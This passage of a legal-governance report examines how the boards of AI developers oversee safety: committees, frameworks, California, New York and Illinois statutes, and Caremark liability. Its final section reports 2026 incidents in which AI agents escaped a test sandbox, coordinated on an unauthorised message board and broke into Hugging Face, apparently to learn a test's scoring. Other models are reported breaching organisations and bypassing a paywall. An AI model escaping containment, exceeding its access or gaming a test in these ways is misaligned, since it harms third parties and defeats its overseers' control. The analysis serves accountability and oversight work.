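After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors heard nearly everything about it from their chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and they seem to have believed him. OpenAI's outside directors relied on Altman in a similar way, but they had stopped believing him. They couldn't check his statements by asking him, and if they asked his staff, he might hear of it. Two other executives sat on the board, but they were no substitute for a separate channel, because Brockman was Altman's ally and Sutskever waited to speak up until he was ready to help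 remove Altman.

The directors learned what they did by accident or from people with grievances. An employee in a hallway can tell a director that something went wrong, but not how often it happens. If the Deployment Safety Board had sent its decisions straight to the outside directors, they would have known which features it had approved without asking Altman. They would also have had a record to show the staff and investors who demanded his return. Direct reporting could have protected Altman too, if his account was accurate.

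OpenAI changed some of this in 2024. Along with the summary of WilmerHale's review, it announced a whistleblower hotline and new directors. In May, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Campbell testified that she had worried about the board that took over after Altman's return because its new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

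## Board safety structures at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's outside directors learned about problems with safety reviews from an employee in a hallway and from executives with grievances. Since then, large developers have published policies that explain, in varying detail, who inside the company hears about dangerous test results. OpenAI has also made commitments to two state attorneys general.

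Public evidence may show that a board committee exists, that managers have promised to send directors certain reports, or that directors received and discussed a particular report. A court hearing an oversight suit would want to know what the directors received and discussed, but public evidence seldom shows this.

Most comparisons between companies rely on their frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed only the text, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

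### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to supervise his own safety decisions, six months after an earlier board had dismissed him partly because it didn't trust what he said about them. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined the committee in June. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would join too.

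OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became more independent in September 2024, when Altman left and Kolter took over as chair. The board set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversaw major model releases and could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation ("the company" below), which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms on safety:

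- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models.
- It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all meetings of its board and board committees. He receives everything that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security.
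- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.

The committee can stop even a model that is within the thresholds, so it doesn't have to accept the staff's judgment that a dangerous capability is absent. The rule about the mission also gives directors who delay a launch a good answer to stockholders who complain about lost revenue.

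The published terms are weaker on what the committee receives. Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report. They send the Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from different departments that advises OpenAI's leaders. The board committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports from those leaders. Like a director's right to inspect records, that power helps little unless the directors know what to ask for.

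Kolter's right to the company board's papers is similarly limited, because they won't tell him about an incident that executives have left out. The 2024 consent or the contract may set out a fuller reporting duty, but OpenAI has published neither. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, asked OpenAI to release the consent and the relevant parts of the contract.

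The best evidence of how the committee works comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. On many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before a final review had themselves caused a delay. He reported no resistance from the company.

Kolter's testimony shows that directors reviewed models before release and got some of what they asked for. It also suggests that the first set of papers was sometimes inadequate. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers.

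### Who helps the committee

The committee's members are part-time directors. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to employees and other resources free of charge, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated in response to a lawyer's question at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

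If the committee has no staff of its own, it depends on the company's employees to run the tests and explain the results, so changes to the teams that do this work affect what directors can learn. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that report to the *Financial Times* and notes that OpenAI disputes it and says the team remains.

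Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year. Kolter was the only such director until the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. He can observe the company's board but has no vote there.

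In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It would be hard for outsiders to judge the committee he has joined that way, since they can't see the papers it receives.

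The structure could complicate a Caremark claim. The company's stockholders would sue its directors, but the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board and could argue that the committee is the company's reporting system. They would probably need to show that the committee's findings reached the company's board, where Kolter and Christiano, the two AI safety researchers, have no vote.

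OpenAI's agreement with the California attorney general has an outside enforcer. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, and senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, staff sent a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two made the decision and shared it, along with both reports, with the board and the trust. The trust was to receive the decision,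 the Safeguards Report and any internal or external feedback before a model was deployed.

Anthropic named the documents its directors would receive, whereas OpenAI gave its committee a right to request them. But Anthropic's policy gave the board and trust a less explicit role in releases. The board approved the policy, and the company consulted the trust about changes to it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decisions. Under Delaware law, the board could still overrule them if it learned of a problem in time.

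Anthropic employees could anonymously report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised a way to take complaints about that officer's conduct to one or more directors. Boeing's ombudsperson has broader access to directors and can raise any neglected safety problem with them.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and that Anthropic explained the change at length. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (April 2026) describes the new version as built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The study scored Anthropic's board oversight using the older documents, so the scores may not reflect its current arrangements. In a Caremark claim, a Risk Report would help the directors most if managers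 had to deliver it to them on a schedule and before major decisions.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four large developers have written much less about their directors. In its framework, Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework. It also aims to alert governments when a model crosses one of its danger thresholds and could seriously endanger the public. The framework is clearer about warning governments than about warning the directors of Google's parent, Alphabet. The board committee that Alphabet agreed to create in its antitrust settlement oversees legal compliance, so it might hear about safety tests that the law requires.

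Meta has clear criteria for releasing a model and assigns decisions to an executive leadership team. Microsoft delegates decisions to named senior executives and commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months. It also subjects its framework to independent internal audit. Internal auditors usually report to a board's audit committee, so Microsoft's directors could learn of problems through these audits. However, Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the audits examined the risks themselves or only whether staff followed procedure.

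xAI's framework protects employees who report violations, including to government agencies when there is an imminent threat to public safety. But it scored 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. xAI also weakened its framework between February and August 2025. For example, it had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, and changed this to "may notify".

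The table compares these commitments. Anthropic's entry is based on the policy in force before February 2026. "None specified" means a company's framework contained no specific commitment to directors.

| Developer | Responsible body | Reports to directors | How often | Power to stop a release | Direct access to safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Any it requires from leadership; the chair also gets the company board's safety papers | Before major releases; no published schedule for incidents | Explicit power for the committee | Reasonable access to company employees for the nonprofit |
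| Anthropic | Full board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Capability and Safeguards Reports | As models are assessed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can reach directors |
| Google and Alphabet | Unnamed "governance bodies"; Alphabet committee for legal compliance | Framework changes; compliance updates | Compliance updates "periodic" | None specified for directors | None specified |
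| Meta | Leadership team of executives | None specified | None specified | Executives decide | None specified |
| Microsoft | Senior executives, with internal audit | None specified | None specified for directors; models re-evaluated every six months | Executives decide | Anonymous reporting channel, not specifically to directors |
| xAI | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified for directors | Whistleblower protection, but no specified route to directors |

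### How twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, supported each score with quotations and reasons, then weighted the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The median score for risk governance, which includes board oversight, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 75%. This was the widest such gap in the study. The researchers suggest that companies could close much of it by borrowing established methods from other industries, whereas some technical problems in assessing AI risk may not yet have a solution. That seems right for board oversight, because a board can discuss safety every quarter without any new research.

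OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% on the criterion for a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. The companies scored differently on a separate criterion, which measured how they report risks to senior management and the board.

| Company | Board risk committee | Reporting to senior management and the board | Risk governance overall |
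|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 75% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 50% | 38% |
| Amazon | 10% or less | 50% | 21% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |
| Cohere | 10% or less | 0% | 7% |

Naver's framework gives the board or its risk committee the final decision, but provides for little structured reporting to inform it. If managers choose what the directors hear, the arrangement has the weakness that the Delaware Supreme Court criticised at Blue Bell.

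Anthropic's score of 25% seems too low as a guide to Caremark liability. In the first Boeing case, Zurn said that boards could design their own systems, so a full board that receives every important report may not need a separate committee. OpenAI's score of 90% reflects its committee's right to obtain information and reverse decisions, but doesn't measure what managers send without being asked. OpenAI also scored 0% for internal audit.

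A developer can also receive half marks for reporting when its reports go only as far as executives. At Amazon, a test result above the critical threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sends evaluation results at least every six months to a "Frontier AI Governance Board" and a committee of executives. The Governance Board consists of three managers and the general counsel, so, like OpenAI's old Deployment Safety Board, it is not a board of directors.

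None of the twelve companies promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference. A director who receives an outside evaluation therefore has no published assurance that managers haven't influenced it.

A board may be well informed even if its company scores low. Microsoft scored highest, at 90%, for explaining how its framework fits into its wider corporate governance, but 10% or less for a board risk committee. Its directors may hear about AI risk through general company procedures. The researchers also acknowledge that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

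### Later ratings of OpenAI

Two reviews from 2026 assess how well OpenAI has kept its agreements with the attorneys general. Both come from critics, so their facts deserve more weight than their verdicts. Not For Private Gain tracked twenty commitments in September. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", the latter mostly because it had no evidence of a breach. The eight included the committee's approval right, since OpenAI had said nothing publicly about the contract that was supposed to create it. The group rated the committee's power to halt releases "compliant" because Kolter had testified about using the committee's authority to delay models.

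The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources. But it had earlier called the final terms of the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, says OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its main criticism is that nine of the eleven nonprofit directors also sit on the company's board. It also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, including the preparedness team, though OpenAI disputes that it dissolved that one.

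### How far the public evidence reaches

OpenAI is the only one of the six developers for which the evidence described here includes sworn testimony that directors used safety information. Its committee has a documented right to demand reports and has twice formally asked for delays, but this does not establish what the committee knew about particular incidents. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models.

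Anthropic promises specific reports in its frameworks, but the frameworks don't show whether directors discussed those reports or asked for changes. Alphabet has agreed to a compliance committee and periodic updates, but hasn't specifically promised AI evaluation results. The published frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and xAI don't identify a board committee responsible for these risks.

Boards don't normally publish their minutes, so directors at any of these companies could be receiving detailed safety briefings that the public doesn't see. They could also be receiving little safety information, as Boeing's stockholders alleged of its board after obtaining board papers. Stockholders can't use Delaware inspection rights to find out at every developer, because Microsoft is a Washington corporation and xAI was formed in Nevada.

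OpenAI's company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose how executives had informed the committee about incidents and when the committee had used its powers. Litigation could also produce that information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the Hugging Face attack is against both the company and the Foundation, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board.

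## Laws that turn AI safety into a compliance matter, 2025 and 2026

Large AI developers wrote their first frontier safety frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, a developer that violates its own framework can also violate California law. New York and Illinois have passed similar statutes, and the European Union has its own rules. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that a board committee at each company would oversee AI safety. These changes make it harder for directors to describe a skipped safety test as an ordinary business risk.

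### What the state laws send to directors

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" to make sure that staff carry out the rest, but the statute doesn't require these practices to involve the board.

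SB 53's whistleblower provisions require a company to give employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

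If a tester reports in January that an executive overrode a failed evaluation, the directors should have her report and the company's answer by April, whether or not the executive wants them to. Blue Bell's board allegedly had no such rule for food safety. But the clause covers complaints and not test results, so if nobody complains, the directors receive nothing and can't tell whether the staff had no concerns or didn't trust the channel. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may also fall outside the clause, because managing these risks isn't part of the job.

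California's SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law sets no deadline for telling the board, so a company could lawfully inform the state before its own directors.

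New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents to the state but requires no reports to directors. Legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will review the incident reports and may add to the reporting rules. The department could model a board-reporting requirement on its cybersecurity rules, which already require security chiefs at banks and insurers to report to the board at least once a year.

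Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the rules on frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

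Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. It also presents the quarterly reporting to directors as an improvement on California's SB 53, but that law has nearly the same clause.

The Illinois audit rules don't require anyone to give the report to the board, but directors could hardly claim ignorance of a published finding that their company was breaking the law. An auditor's list of material deviations would be much closer to a red flag than the general updates that Zurn considered in the second Boeing suit.

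### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for these risks at each level of the organisation, including the level that supervises management. A board committee can fill that supervisory role, and someone must assure it that the company's safety processes are adequate. The code also accepts "another suitable independent body", so a developer might not have to use its own board.

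Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that maximum is far more than any penalty under the state laws.

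Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Under the terms quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee will "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors, and ensure the company fixes any problems they find.

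On paper, this is closer to what the Delaware Supreme Court wanted at Blue Bell than anything in the state laws. The people who run and check the controls report to the committee, so their reports don't have to pass through the chief executive. The duty to ensure that problems are fixed is also stricter than *Caremark*, which requires only a good-faith effort.

But nobody can enforce the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It doesn't set a testing method or establish a common government-appointed auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill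 with similar principles.

The accord is voluntary, but it could still matter in court. In the first Boeing case, Zurn treated a director's false public claims about the board's safety oversight as evidence that he knew what the board should have been doing. If a company signs the accord and its board never creates the committee, stockholders could make a similar argument. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent safety committee might therefore violate SB 53.

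| | Deadline for reporting incidents | What directors receive | Outside checks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Employees' safety reports and the company's responses, every quarter | No audit | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Nothing specified | No audit | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
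| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The same as in California | Annual independent audit | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Assurance on safety processes, to the board or another supervisory body | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the code |
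| White House accord | None | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | Independent auditor or evaluator | None |

### Why a legal duty changes an oversight claim

The argument that these laws expose boards to more liability goes like this:

1. Delaware courts rarely, if ever, hold directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk, which helped SolarWinds' directors.
2. Before 2026, most safety testing at AI developers was voluntary in the United States, so directors could call a decision to skip it a business judgment.
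3. The new laws require some of this work. A developer must follow its own framework, report certain incidents, and tell the truth about both.
4. Directors aren't free to decide whether the company obeys the law, so they must make a good-faith effort to find out whether it does.
5. At a company whose main product is advanced AI, a court could well regard compliance with these laws as mission-critical and expect the board itself to oversee it.
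6. A board with no system for learning about compliance is therefore more exposed than it was in 2025.

The third step removes an obstacle for stockholders. After the Citigroup ruling, a developer's lawyers could have dismissed its safety framework as an "aspirational standard". In California, a large developer that violates its framework now faces a civil penalty.

The fifth step is less certain. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School blog post on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that modify the mechanisms by which they improve), acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of such systems as mission-critical. Delaware courts developed that concept in cases about food, drugs and aircraft, where people can die. But the California legislature also defined catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and injuries, so an AI developer looks similar to an aircraft maker in this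 respect.

SB 53 also covers models the public never sees. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the Stanford post, a general counsel should present such work to the board as a compliance and safety obligation rather than as a way to improve efficiency.

Stockholders can't sue under the New York or Illinois statutes, which expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's has no such clause, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These limits probably don't block a Caremark claim, because the stockholder would be suing over the directors' duty to the company. Federal food law doesn't give private parties a right to sue either, but the claim against Blue Bell's directors still went ahead.

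### Narrow duties and home-made frameworks

The new legal duties cover a narrow set of incidents. Under all three state laws, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's computers but injured nobody, that might not count as a critical safety incident under any of the three laws.

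The state penalties are also small. A derivative suit recovers the company's losses, and a $1 million fine for a late report wouldn't justify years of litigation. The laws matter more when a violation contributes to a much larger loss. If a developer skipped a test its framework requires, and someone then used the released model to help carry out an attack, the company could lose billions of dollars through lawsuits and reduced sales. Stockholders could point to the skipped test as a breach of the law, but they would still have to show that the board's failure caused the loss.

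A stronger objection is that companies write much of what they must obey. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for frameworks and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. Cautious lawyers will prefer a promise of "appropriate testing", which a developer probably can't break, to a promise to run ten tests before every release, so the law could make frameworks vaguer. New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase missing from California's law.

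Frameworks that companies write themselves can also help directors. Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, promised that staff would send certain safety reports to the board. If a framework covered by SB 53 contains such a promise, management can break the law by not delivering the report. The board could therefore make its own reporting rules legally binding by insisting that the company put them in the framework. The company could later remove them, but it would have to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

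### Bad faith is still the main obstacle

A company's violation of one of these laws doesn't show that its directors acted in bad faith. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, write that directors normally aren't personally liable for a company's violations unless they are directly involved or "completely neglect" their supervisory duties. TransUnion's directors won even though their company had allegedly violated a regulator's order, because they had overseen an effort to comply.

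The Stanford post argues that a board has a bad-faith problem if it ignored its lawyers' advice about SB 53, but not if they never mentioned the law. That seems too generous to the uninformed board, because under *Marchand* a court can infer bad faith when a board has made no effort to oversee a mission-critical risk, even if nobody warned the directors. The directors of a large AI developer would also struggle to claim that they had never heard of California's best-known AI safety law. But a lawyer's honest failure to mention one reporting deadline would rarely be enough to make them liable.

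Directors could also argue that the quarterly reports required by California and Illinois are a board-level reporting system. They would have a better case than Blue Bell's directors, because food safety rules didn't require anyone to report to the board. But directors who relied only on these reports of employees' complaints wouldn't know whether the company had run its tests or reported an incident on time. Once a complaint describes a specific violation, directors who ignore it risk liability under Caremark's second prong.

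The laws therefore most affect boards that do nothing. A board can greatly reduce its legal risk by having someone report regularly on compliance with the framework and the incident rules, and by following up on problems. This costs little compared with developing a model, but it would satisfy Delaware law more easily than it would make a dangerous model safe.

### Which developers Delaware law reaches

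The state safety laws apply whether or not a developer is incorporated in Delaware. New York's law, for example, covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. But directors' duties depend on where the company is incorporated.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Effect on an oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's for-profit company | Delaware | *Caremark* applies, though the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board |
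| Anthropic | Delaware | *Caremark* applies |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Delaware | *Caremark* applies |
| Meta | Delaware at the time of its 2025 oversight trial | *Caremark* applied to that case |
| Microsoft | Washington | Courts haven't decided whether the claim exists |
| xAI | Nevada; its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas company | Directors have stronger statutory protection from damages |

In December 2025, Washington's Court of Appeals declined to decide whether the state recognises Caremark claims, according to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026). Starbucks stockholders had claimed that the company's directors utterly failed to oversee its labour practices, and the court dismissed their suit because they hadn't shown demand futility. It used Delaware's test for demand futility, and Washington courts often follow Delaware where their own law is undeveloped. But the law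 firm thinks stockholders in Washington may have to allege intentional or knowing misconduct if the company's charter protects its directors, which could be harder than showing bad faith in Delaware.

Nevada's corporation statute protects directors and officers from damages by default unless their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for listed companies and others that opt in. A listed Texas company can also set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for stockholders who want to bring a derivative suit. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a 3% minimum would rule out almost everyone except founders and large institutions.

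The AI safety laws could make more difference in states such as Nevada than in Delaware. A Nevada director who knowingly ignored a voluntary safety policy would probably not be liable for a knowing violation of law. Stockholders have a much better argument if California law requires the company to follow that policy, and the director knows this and lets the company break it. They would still need to prove what the director knew, and a lack of board papers on safety wouldn't be enough by itself.

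### Who can sue at a private or founder-controlled company

An employee with a few shares in a private Delaware developer can bring a derivative suit, but someone who holds only stock options can't, because an option isn't yet a share. Few stockholders have much reason to sue. Employees may fear for their careers, and venture funds want founders to accept their money in future deals. A large technology company that invests in a developer may also depend on the developer's models. If another company buys the developer, its former stockholders usually lose the right to continue a derivative suit.

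At a founder-controlled company, outside stockholders can't vote out the directors without the founder's agreement, so a lawsuit is one of their few options. They can argue that the directors' personal or business ties to the founder keep them from judging a claim fairly. Under Delaware's test, those ties count only if the founder personally benefited from the alleged misconduct or faces a substantial likelihood of liability. Such a claim can still reach trial, as the suit against Meta's directors did.

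OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. While such a company is private, stockholders must own at least 2% of its shares, alone or together, to sue over how its directors balance profit against other interests. At a company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. New York and Illinois will require private developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more, which would identify some of the investors able to sue alone. Neither law clearly requires the state to publish the owners' names.

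The 2% threshold doesn't apply to a Caremark claim, which concerns good-faith oversight rather than the balance between profit and public benefit. A balancing claim is also less likely to lead to damages, because Delaware doesn't treat a failure to balance these interests by directors without a conflict of interest as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of exculpation, unless the charter says so. The threshold would matter less after a stock market listing, because stockholders could then sue over the balance with shares worth $2 million.

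## The incidents and lawsuits of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. By mid-November, four advocacy groups and the state of California had sued companies, but no directors, over this and similar incidents. Enough about the attack is now public to work out how a stockholder might argue a Caremark claim over it, and which evidence is missing.

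### What happened, and who knew when

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got online, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and entered Hugging Face's systems.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August 2026, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

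Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic reported three breaches by its models (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The advocacy groups' lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites press reports of several more incidents. Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

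If a date is marked "unknown" in the table, the company may have published it elsewhere or given it to a regulator, so the entry doesn't mean that the company hid it.

| Incident | When it happened | When staff knew | When directors heard | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Warning signs appeared weeks earlier; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | By 24 July; exact date unknown | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were |
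| OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | By 23 September |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 12 October |
| Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 October |

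Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Some employees knew about the agents' message board but apparently didn't alert the executives who handle security incidents, and it isn't clear why. An OpenAI spokesperson said that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

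At Boeing, the managers who complained in 2018 knew they were describing a danger. OpenAI's employees may have seen something odd without understanding that agents were escaping. If so, they would not have known there was a danger to report to the board. The question of what staff understood also arises at Anthropic, which disclosed its three breaches about three months after the earliest of the tests. If its staff had only just discovered the breaches, the delay came from poor monitoring. If they had known since April, someone decided not to tell the public, and the directors would need to ask whether anyone had also decided not to tell the board.

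OpenAI's directors must have known about the Hugging Face attack by 24 July, when Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. The committee could have heard on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, or a day later with everyone else.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

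State officials started asking questions within weeks. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California opened an investigation in September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state then subpoenaed OpenAI about other incidents too, a week after the company disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

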